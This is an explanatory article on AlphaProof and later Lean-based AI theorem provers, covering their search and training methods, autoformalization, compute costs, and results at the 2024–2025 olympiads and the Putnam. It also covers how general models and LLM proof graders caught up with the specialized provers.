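When a state has several subgoals, which DeepMind calls an AND node, the search has to prove all of them. It therefore replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, which favors the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. In the example above, 1 − *Q* is about 0.02 for the 3-step subgoal and 0.04 for the 5-step subgoal, so the search favors the 5-step one. This order makes sense because any work on the easy subgoal is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

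AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a step until it has a proof. It can do this because it has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

### Eighty million formal problems

When DeepMind started, mathematicians had written millions of problems in ordinary language but very few in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the problems into Lean, but not their proofs, which AlphaProof was supposed to find.

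Experts first translated about 2,500 problems, from school algebra to olympiad level, by hand. For about 50 of them, they also wrote out their reasoning. The standard Gemini model used these as examples to generate reasoning for the rest, which gave the team about 7,000 training examples.

The translator was then trained on problems that already had a correct Lean version written by an expert. Its statements usually looked different from the expert's, so comparing the text was useless. A version of AlphaProof given little compute tried to prove in Lean that the two statements were equivalent. If it succeeded, the translation joined the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Lean's verdicts were thus training the translator as well as the prover, but only where an expert's version already existed.

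Before the 2024 olympiad, the team tested the translator on 50 past olympiad problems, allowing it one final answer for each. A panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of the translations correct. The percentages by subject correspond to 13 of 16 in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On 50 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, the translator got 64% right.

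DeepMind used a translator to turn about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. There are more statements than problems because the team generated several versions of each problem and repeated the process whenever the translator improved. Many problems ask for an answer, such as "find all *n* for which ...", but a formal statement must already contain one, so the team collected plausible answers and inserted them.

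The translator was only about 60% accurate on olympiad problems, so a large share of the 80 million statements must have been mistranslated. This did surprisingly little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated statement. For example, x² ≥ x is true for every integer x. If the translator declares x to be a real number instead, the statement becomes false, since x = ½ gives ¼ on the left and ½ on the right. AlphaProof can disprove it with that counterexample, Lean can check the disproof, and the network can learn from the steps.

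A mistranslated problem can still be used for training because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If the reward were based on known answers, the recorded answer might not fit the changed problem, and training would then penalize correct solutions.

This tolerance has limits. Some errors make a statement trivial, for instance by introducing contradictory assumptions, and the prover learns very little from such statements. If the translator produced only nonsense, the prover would learn to prove nonsense. DeepMind presumably worked on accuracy for this reason, even though Hubert and colleagues say that any formal statement is useful for training, however unfaithful. A wrong translation also doesn't help someone who wants the original problem solved, and at the olympiad DeepMind relied on human translators.

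### Proving, disproving and choosing what to practise

For each attempt, a program called the matchmaker chose a statement and selected at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. Disproving a statement in Lean means proving its negation, so the same network and search could do both.

The matchmaker spent most of the computing on problems at the edge of AlphaProof's ability. Every problem had full priority for its first eight attempts, and kept it after that only if recent attempts had mixed results. Hubert and colleagues report that a problem AlphaProof consistently failed to solve got a tenth of full priority, and one it had proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth. The matchmaker never assigned a statement again after AlphaProof had disproved it.

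The size of the search also depended on the record. It started at 250 simulations, or trips down the tree, and grew by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000. A hard problem thus got a more thorough search before the matchmaker mostly stopped assigning it.

When Lean accepted one of AlphaProof's proofs or disproofs, AlphaProof added the state–tactic pairs from it to its training data. The policy learned to predict the tactic that had worked in each state, and the value learned to predict how many steps remained. The network did not train on failed attempts. About 10% of the training data continued to come from Mathlib.

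During training, AlphaProof became able to settle a steadily growing share of the 80 million statements, and it needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more simulations.

### What the training cost

Hubert and colleagues report the compute used in each stage in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one day of running a TPU, a chip that Google designed for machine learning.

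| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Learning from Mathlib's 300,000 state–tactic pairs | 10 |
| Translating 1 million problems into 80 million statements | 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 |

The total excludes the initial training on general code and mathematics. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $3 per TPU-hour, 180,000 TPU-days would cost about $4 million to $13 million. The labour in Mathlib would have cost somewhat more, $10 million to $25 million by the estimate above.

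Mathlib was important to AlphaProof. The stage took only 10 TPU-days because people had already spent many years writing the proofs. AlphaProof also used Mathlib's definitions, theorems and tactics in every attempt it made, during and after training.

The library held enough proofs to teach a network how to write Lean, but far too few problems to practise on. DeepMind filled the gap by using computing power to translate problems into Lean, after experts had worked on the first 2,500 examples. DeepMind's researchers concede that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

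### Training on a single problem

When an ordinary search failed, AlphaProof could resume training to solve that one problem, a method DeepMind calls test-time reinforcement learning. This lets the system learn even when none of its attempts at the problem itself earns a reward.

The process began with variants of the target problem. Gemini generated these with the help of 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant. The variants included special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, analogous problems and steps of an imagined proof. Another program made small systematic changes to the hypotheses and the goal. The most promising variants then seeded further ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of different statements for each target.

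The team required only that Lean could parse the variants, so no human had to check whether they were true. A copy of the trained network then went through the same loop as before, trying to prove or disprove the variants and learning from its successes. The original problem was always among the tasks. Solving one easier variant could give the network a method it needed for the next. Once the network proved the original problem, the matchmaker stopped assigning that problem and its variants.

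In the largest experiment, this approach used an average of 500 TPU-days per problem, or 129,000 TPU-days for the 258 problems in one of the tests. That is more than the entire main training used.

### Results by computing budget

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean by hand:

- miniF2F consists mostly of high-school competition problems. The team used a corrected version, because the original included false statements and statements with contradictory assumptions.
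- Formal-imo contains 258 past olympiad problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, staff at Google wrote some of the statements and adapted others from miniF2F and Mathlib's archive.
- PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam. The team reserved 189 of them, all from even-numbered years since 1990, for testing.

| Average computing per problem | miniF2F | formal-imo | PutnamBench |
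|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best published result on miniF2F before July 2024 was 43.4%, although that was on the uncorrected version of the benchmark. AlphaProof more than doubled that score with two minutes on one chip, so most of the improvement on easier problems came from training rather than from long searches.

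Extra computing time helped on the harder sets, but the gains required very large increases. On formal-imo, going from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added about 10 percentage points, and going from 12 hours to 500 days, a factor of 1,000, added another 15.

To keep the test problems out of the training data, the team removed every problem that looked too similar to a test problem before translation. They could not rule out that the general text used in the first stage included English discussions of old olympiad problems, a risk that did not apply to problems from a new olympiad.

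### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the organizers released the 2024 olympiad problems. Each olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof worked on five of the problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, worked on the geometry problem.

Human experts translated the five problems into Lean. The judges had agreed to this beforehand because they cared more whether the system could solve the problems than whether it could translate them. As a side experiment, the team ran the automatic translator, which got problems 1, 2 and 6 right, the same three that AlphaProof solved. Human translation was therefore probably not essential to the score, although someone would still have had to recognize which translations were correct.

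AlphaProof also had help with the answers. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of *n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. The solver has to discover that the answer is the even integers before proving it. For problems like this, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers, using Python to experiment.

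AlphaProof then tried to disprove the candidates, with ten minutes of search for each. It had already practiced disproving statements that were mistranslated. A wrong guess such as "all integers" fails quickly, because α = 1 and *n* = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

Each proof took two to three days of test-time training to find. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the official rules and gave all three full marks. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved either of the two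 combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

The comparison with human medallists was loose because AlphaProof had more time. When *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the result to Lean users, Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems given three days. He still thought AlphaProof had easily beaten everything before it. According to Scientific American, Gowers took a similar view and expected the running times to fall.

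Lean users also found the proofs strange. Floris van Doorn, a Mathlib maintainer, pointed out that the solution to problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It then solves the whole problem in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Elsewhere the code contains symbols that do nothing. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, took this as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from human proofs.

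The reward helps to explain the clutter, because it didn't measure whether a person could follow the argument. AlphaProof lost a point for each tactic on the longest branch, so meaningless symbols inside a tactic or an extra step on a shorter branch didn't lower its reward.

Such proofs are also hard to maintain. Commenting on the *Nature* paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow reported that a published proof no longer compiled. A tactic it used had since changed. The proof is still valid in the version of Lean and Mathlib that AlphaProof wrote it for, but anyone keeping it in a growing library would have to repair it.

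### Geometry, combinatorics and the limits of the infrastructure

AlphaProof did not attempt the geometry problem because, as Hubert and colleagues explain, Mathlib lacked basic notions of olympiad geometry, such as incircles and congruence, so many of the problems were impractical even to state. Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, had run into the same obstacle when he wrote Lean versions of the problems on that year's shortlist. In *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*, Myers (2025) recalls that he left out geometry because too many definitions were missing.

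Volunteers have been filling the gap since then. By July 2025, Myers could cleanly state three of the shortlisted geometry problems, including the one from the olympiad itself, but at least four others needed definitions that Mathlib still lacked. Proving the problems required further work. In November 2025, *PRs towards IMO geometry 2024 P4* (Myers, 2025) listed 14 open contributions to Mathlib towards a Lean solution of the 2024 problem, and Myers expected to need quite a few more.

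AI could already do olympiad geometry at the time. AlphaGeometry 2 used its own deduction engine and its own formal language, designed for such problems. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, it solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. In 2024, Lean lacked a description of geometry, which people could supply with enough work.

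It is tempting to explain combinatorics in the same way. The translator and the prover were both at their weakest there:

| Subject | Correct translations (50 olympiad problems) | Proved with 2 TPU-minutes (formal-imo) | Proved with 500 TPU-days (formal-imo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 38.6% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 11.2% | 20.3% |

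Humans also find combinatorics hard to put into Lean. These problems often describe a game or procedure in everyday words, which the translator has to turn into exact definitions. DeepMind's experts spent a day translating problem 5 of the 2024 olympiad without getting it right. The team left a 2012 problem about a guessing game with a liar out of formal-imo because they judged that translating it wasn't worth the time.

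One possible explanation is that bad translations left AlphaProof with too few real combinatorics problems to practise on. They could not have hurt its test results directly, because people wrote the test statements by hand. A shortage of useful lemmas in Mathlib could also have hurt the training.

The other possibility is that the problems were harder. The essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* argues that the medium and hard problems AlphaProof failed to solve required deeper understanding and more creativity. The 2025 olympiad gives this some support. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental language models from Google and OpenAI, which wrote their proofs in ordinary English, solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. The sixth was again a combinatorics problem, about tiling a 2025 × 2025 grid (TBPN Digest, *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind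 and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Those systems did not need Lean, so Lean cannot explain their failure. But this was one problem, and Epoch AI considered it much harder than anything an AI system had solved by then.

The evidence therefore supports a firm conclusion about geometry but only a weak one about combinatorics. Mathlib could not express the geometry problems, while a system with a suitable language solved most of them. Poor translation and poor proving went together in combinatorics, but either could have resulted from the subject's difficulty. The perfect scores of 2026 show that olympiad combinatorics was not permanently out of reach, but not what had held AlphaProof back.

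DeepMind could have tested the first explanation by giving the translator more hand-written examples in combinatorics. Writing them might not have taken long. Myers (2025), in *formal-imo (discussion)*, guesses that the liar's game would take an hour or two to state, though quite likely several days to prove. Training requires only the statements. At that rate, one expert could write a thousand of them in a year or less, unless many were like problem 5.

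## Prover models after AlphaProof

Lean and Mathlib are free, so other groups were able to build provers with the same checker and library as DeepMind. AlphaProof ran a search in which Lean checked every tactic. From 2025 on, most new systems instead had a language model write a complete proof, or one lemma at a time, and revise it when Lean reported an error. By early 2026, general-purpose models working this way had matched the best specialized provers on a new set of competition problems.

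### Writing the whole proof at once

In whole-proof generation, a language model reads a formal statement, reasons about it in ordinary language and then writes the entire Lean proof. Lean checks the proof once, and training rewards the model if the proof passes. The method does not use a search tree or estimate how many steps remain.

Kimina-Prover Preview, from April 2025, was an early large model of this kind. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning (*Kimina-Prover Preview*, 2025). The model first needed examples of how to reason towards a proof, so the team collected finished Lean proofs along with versions in ordinary language, and had general models reconstruct the reasoning that connected the two (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025).

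Developers usually let a prover model try each test problem many times and count the problem as solved if Lean accepts at least one proof. Kimina-Prover Preview solved 52.9% of miniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, with one attempt per problem and 80.7% with 8,192. The second figure is useful only because Lean can identify a correct proof among thousands of wrong ones.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) got better results from smaller models that summer, partly by using other developers' models. The team started from Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and used DeepSeek's open prover to write the proofs for the first stage of training. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 50,000 problems into Lean as training examples for their own translator. Better translation was needed because people who inspected a sample of unsolved problems from an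 existing dataset found faulty formal statements in more than 80% of them.

When the model failed at a problem, the team created easier, related ones. They used the Lean tactic `extract_goal` to turn the unfinished parts of a failed proof into new statements. A language model also proposed simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Some of the new statements were false, so the team also added their negations to the training set.

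In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to write a complete proof in half the tasks and repair a failed proof, given Lean's error messages, in the other half. The team used only problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 88.1% of miniF2F, or 90.4% if it could repair each attempt twice.

Training on pass/fail rewards made the model more reliable on a single attempt, but it also made its attempts more alike, so the model solved fewer problems within 32 attempts than before. Lin and colleagues countered this by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version.

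### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also from April 2025, learned from proofs that two other models had put together in pieces. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, was poor at writing complete Lean proofs but good at planning them. It wrote a sketch in which `sorry` stood in for the details. For the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, a sketch could look like this:

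```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal. The last line uses `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, to derive the theorem from the two subgoals. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning about the `sorry`s, so the subgoals are enough to prove the theorem.

A prover with 7 billion parameters then worked on each subgoal. It could prove `h2` by treating even and odd n separately, and `h3` by checking the three possible remainders on division by 3. Once the prover had proved every subgoal, the software replaced each `sorry` with the corresponding proof to complete the proof of the theorem.

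DeepSeek also used each subgoal as a practice problem in two forms, once alone and once with the earlier subgoals as assumptions.

Next, Ren and colleagues selected problems that the small prover could not solve whole but had solved in pieces. They combined the pieces into full proofs, attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each, and used the results to train a single 671-billion-parameter model both to plan and to prove. This gave them only hundreds of examples, so most of the remaining improvement had to come from reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

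The model's proofs often departed from its plan, so early in training the developers also penalized proofs that left out planned subgoals. They report that this improved accuracy on complex theorems.

### Agents that use Lean as a tool

An agent chooses when to consult Lean, whereas a whole-proof model gets Lean's feedback only after finishing a proof and a tactic search must consult Lean at every step. Seed-Prover 1.5, an agent that ByteDance presented in December 2025, works one lemma at a time and can use Lean, a search engine for Mathlib, and Python for numerical experiments. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) limits each attempt to 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens of text.

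An invented run on the divisibility theorem shows how this works:

1. The model factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and decides to prove divisibility by 2 and by 3 separately.
2. It submits a proof that 2 divides n³ − n. Lean accepts the lemma, and the software stores it so that the model never has to write it again.
3. It submits a proof that 3 divides n³ − n but covers only two of the three remainders. Lean returns the missing case as an unsolved goal.
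4. It searches Mathlib for a useful theorem, adds the missing case and resubmits. Lean accepts.
5. It submits the theorem itself, citing both lemmas. Lean accepts, and the attempt earns a reward of 1.

An attempt that runs out of calls or text earns −1, however many lemmas it proved on the way. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_{i,t}\Big).$$

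The sums run over every attempt *i* and every token *t* in it, and |*o*ᵢ| is the attempt's length. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The advantage *Â* estimates how much better the attempt went than expected.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 3 attempts out of 10. Its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the advantage is about 1.4 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. Minimizing *L* makes the tokens in successful attempts, including the reasoning and searches, more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can go. If ε_high were 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt by more than 20% would not reduce *L* any further.

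ByteDance removed problems from the training set if the starting model proved them more than three times in trial runs or could not prove them under any prompt. The divisibility theorem would have been too easy to include. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the model's success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

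For harder problems, ByteDance added two more models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a sketch made of lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs. The agent tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system splits the lemma into smaller ones.

Training the sketch writer required a different reward. Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas implies the theorem, but not that the lemmas are true or any easier to prove than the theorem. ByteDance used language models to look for false lemmas and to score the sketch. A sketch earned 1 if it had at least three lemmas, passed Lean and received a score of at least 0.7 from the models, and −1 otherwise. The models are less reliable than Lean, but their mistakes waste computing time without letting a false theorem through, because the final proof still has to pass Lean.

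Harmonic's Aristotle stayed closer to AlphaProof. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes a search over tactics that merges equivalent states, so it explores a graph rather than a tree. The network is a large language model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before each move and leaves comments in the code to read in later steps. Harmonic had to force the model to write comments early in training, but later the reward alone was enough to keep it writing them.

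This search runs inside a second loop, in which a language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs and translates the lemma statements into Lean. If the search fails to prove the theorem, the model receives the list of lemmas the search did prove and revises the rest. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle can keep training on its attempts at a single hard problem.

### Scores on the old benchmarks

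Progress on miniF2F and PutnamBench was fast:

| System | First reported | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | April 2025 | 80.7% (8,192 attempts) | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 49 of 658 (1,024 attempts) |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% ("medium" setting) | 331 of 660 (18 H20-days) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 92.6% (1,024 attempts, with repairs) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts) |
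| HILBERT | September 2025 | 99.2% (hundreds of model calls on harder problems) | 70.0% (1,840 attempts on average) |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | – | 580 of 660 (10 H20-days) |

An H20-day is one day on an H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The per-problem budgets differ too much for a strict ranking. In their survey of the field, *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that the Lean versions and even the problem statements also vary. Lin and colleagues give DeepSeek's PutnamBench total as 47, not 49.

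*Seed-Prover 1.5* compares its 87.9% with AlphaProof's 56.1%, but AlphaProof's figure covers only DeepMind's 189 test problems, not the whole benchmark. The gap is still wide enough that Seed-Prover 1.5 was very probably the stronger system on such problems.

### The 2025 olympiad and the 2025 Putnam

New competitions give a cleaner test because no model can have seen the problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Aristotle solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Four of its proofs were in Lean, and a separate program solved the geometry problem. ByteDance's first Seed-Prover took silver, according to Lean FRO. *LeanGeo* (2025), a paper on a geometry library for Lean, credits Seed-Prover with four complete solutions. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports five for the older system, but only in its "heavy" setting, so the fifth probably came after the competition.

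Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved the same five problems, using up to 20 H20 GPU-days per problem. The first problem took 16.5 hours, longer than both contest sessions combined.

The Putnam of December 2025 has twelve problems. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, solved eight of them in Lean during the competition and the other four later. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, compare it with three other systems. The last column below adds up their counts for the ten problems that all four solved, leaving out comments and blank lines:

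| System | Problems solved | Lines of Lean for ten shared problems |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 10 | 1,729 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 | 12,142 |
| AxiomProver | 12 | 7,395 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 | 6,687 |

Seed-Prover 1.5 found its eleven proofs within nine hours, using up to 40 H20 GPU-days per problem. Aristotle solved the fewest problems but wrote by far the shortest proofs, as expected from a search over single tactics.

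### General models catch up

Numina-Lean-Agent is the only system in the table whose developers did not train a prover. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to other language models, a theorem search engine and Lean. Most problems had a budget of about $50. The hardest, A5, had a budget of about $1,000 and took 34 hours, and B6 had about $300, so the whole set cost at most roughly $1,800.

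Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With Lean and the search tools but no informal proofs, Claude solved four problems. It solved eleven when it could ask Gemini 3 Pro for a proof in ordinary language, which a second copy of Gemini had to approve three times. Adding a separate sub-agent for the key lemma of A5 brought the total to twelve. Finding the mathematical ideas was therefore harder for Claude than writing Lean.

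The shift had begun by July 2025, when Jiang and colleagues reported that Delta-Prover, a system built on the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 95.9% of miniF2F with up to 16,384 attempts. HILBERT was a hybrid that used Gemini to plan the proofs and Goedel-Prover-V2 to fill in the Lean code.

By autumn 2026, an agent running on a cheap general model could solve most of PutnamBench. In *LEVER*, Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. They ranked the problems by how much an earlier agent had spent on them, set aside the 50 most expensive and tested on 80 of the next 100. An agent working in one long conversation solved 80.0% of these for at most $3 each. LEVER gives each subgoal its own short conversation and always works on the partial proof that looks cheapest to finish. It solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95.

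Seed-Prover 1.5's budget of ten H20-days would cost $240 to $480 at an assumed $1 to $2 per GPU-hour. The cost of a typical Putnam proof thus seems to have fallen more than a hundredfold in ten months, although a 2026 model may have seen published solutions to these old problems.

In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved on to research-level material in November. Their agent, using the general models GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, proved about 83% of 248 theorems from theoretical computer science on the first try. It also completed Lean proofs of three results that OpenAI had published without full verification. One of these needed about a hundred auxiliary claims.

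These results suggest that a group with access to a strong general model no longer needs to train its own prover. Prover training mainly taught models to write correct Lean, and general models now do that well. The benefits of this training can also become outdated quickly, because the developers of a specialized prover have to train again when a better model comes out, while users of Numina-Lean-Agent can switch to it the same day.

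Training on Lean's verdicts may still be useful. Seed-Prover 1.5 improved a great deal during such training, and without its helper models it solved more of PutnamBench than the first Seed-Prover had with far more computing. Anthropic and DeepSeek may also have used Lean proofs and Lean rewards to train their general models. If so, the training has moved into larger models, where its effect is harder to measure.

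Some developers still build models for Lean. In March 2026 the French company Mistral released Leanstral, which Lean FRO calls the first open-source coding agent designed for Lean 4. Version 1.5 followed. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Mistral aims Leanstral at formalization projects rather than competition problems. In such projects an agent has to fit its work into a large body of existing code.

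### Shared tools and the cost of entry

AlphaProof's developers had to build many of their own tools and nearly all their formal problems, but later groups could start from software and data that others had published.

Starting Lean and loading Mathlib can take longer than checking a short proof, so training systems use servers that keep copies of Lean running with the library already loaded. The Kimina team released one such server as open source. Lean-LSP-MCP gives an agent the information a human sees in the editor, such as the current goals and error messages. Search engines such as LeanSearch and LeanDex find theorems from a description in ordinary language, which helps because models tend to cite theorems that don't exist.

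Formal problems also became a shared resource. LeanDojo extracts proof states and tactics from Mathlib, and Lean Workbook is a large public set of translated problems. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 on public collections and its own translations of textbooks, and Liu and colleagues then used ByteDance's Lean versions of the 2025 Putnam problems. Lean Eval, a public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, launched in June 2026. A month later it received a 1.2-million-line disproof, written with human help, of an Erdős conjecture about unit distances.

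Mistakes in a shared problem set affect every team that uses it. ByteDance's team found serious translation errors in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. When they ran Seed-Prover 1.5 on Erdős problems, it sometimes proved a trivial version because the formal statement was wrong, and they had to remove those cases from their results.

Entering the field has become much cheaper since AlphaProof, which used 180,000 TPU-days. Jain and colleagues, five researchers at Columbia University, could run LEVER on all 80 of their test problems for about $76 because others had already built the checker and the library, written the problems and trained the model.

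## Proofs found with Lean and without it

By early 2026 general language models could write Lean as well as the specialized provers, but this doesn't show that Lean made them good at mathematics. A laboratory can use Lean as a reward in training, give it to a model as a tool during the search for a proof, or use it only to check a finished proof. This last use makes the result more certain but doesn't help find the proof.

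### Gold medals in ordinary English

The best evidence that AI can find proofs without Lean comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, with proofs in ordinary English. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google's score was officially certified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, and wrote four of the proofs in Lean.

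In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof needed people to translate the problems into Lean, and it took two to three days for each proof. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in English, answered within the contest's time limit and scored seven points more than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together.

So a model could reach gold without using Lean in its search. Lean may still have played a part in training. Google DeepMind credited new reinforcement learning techniques and "theorem-proving data", among other things, and did not say whether any of that data was formal. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time. Neither company published its method.

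AI systems that wrote proofs in English also did well on research problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their unfinished research, in a project called First Proof. Liu reports that expert reviewers judged about five of the solutions by OpenAI's internal model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six by Aletheia, a DeepMind agent. For a second round of ten problems, about thirty referees graded the work of four AI systems without knowing which system had written each solution. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* reports that the best of them, ProofCouncil, solved six.

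The second round had 39 submissions, and each needed two or three referees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out that the organizers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. A laboratory that trains on English proofs therefore needs an automatic grader.

### Training without a proof checker

Training on problems with known final answers teaches a model to reason at length, and some of that ability carries over to proofs.

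To reward the proof itself, a laboratory can have a language model grade it. DeepSeek has published one of the most detailed accounts. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with proofs that experts had scored 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if broadly sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If the expert's score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier earned

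$$1-|s'-s|.$$

A verifier could predict the right score for a bad proof while listing faults that the proof did not contain. The team therefore trained a model for "meta-verification", which checks whether the listed faults are real, and lowered the verifier's reward if they were not.

The verifier then served as the reward for a proof generator. The generator had to write a proof and also assess it, and its reward was

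$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

provided that the output had the right format. The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high if the generator's assessment of its own proof is accurate. Suppose the generator writes a worthless proof. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns 0, and if it correctly describes what is wrong, it earns up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns up to 1. The generator thus has a reason to look for its own mistakes and fix them before it finishes.

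As the proofs became harder to grade, the team labeled them automatically by running the verifier many times on each one and using meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. In the last rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones. With heavy computation at test time, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam.

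This result shows more clearly than those from OpenAI and Google that a formal reward is not necessary for olympiad gold, because the recipe is public and does not include Lean. The base model's training data probably included some Lean code among other web text.

Model graders of this kind were good enough to train an olympiad champion in 2025, but a year later the strongest general models could still overlook an error in a research paper. OSVerify, an agent for checking research papers, is structured like DeepSeek's system, with one part that proposes errors and another that tries to confirm them. Liu, one of its developers, reports that it found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked all of these mistakes. In a number theory paper, OSVerify found an error that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had missed over 12 rounds of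 review.

### AlphaProof Nexus: open problems in Lean

DeepMind has tried to solve Paul Erdős's open problems both with Lean and without it, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of AlphaProof Nexus, which works in Lean.

The basic agent runs a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop. It starts from a Lean file with the theorem stated and `sorry` in place of the proof. The model edits the file, Lean compiles it, and any error message goes back to the model for its next edit. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment with its findings and a new session continues from there. Several copies can run in parallel without sharing anything.

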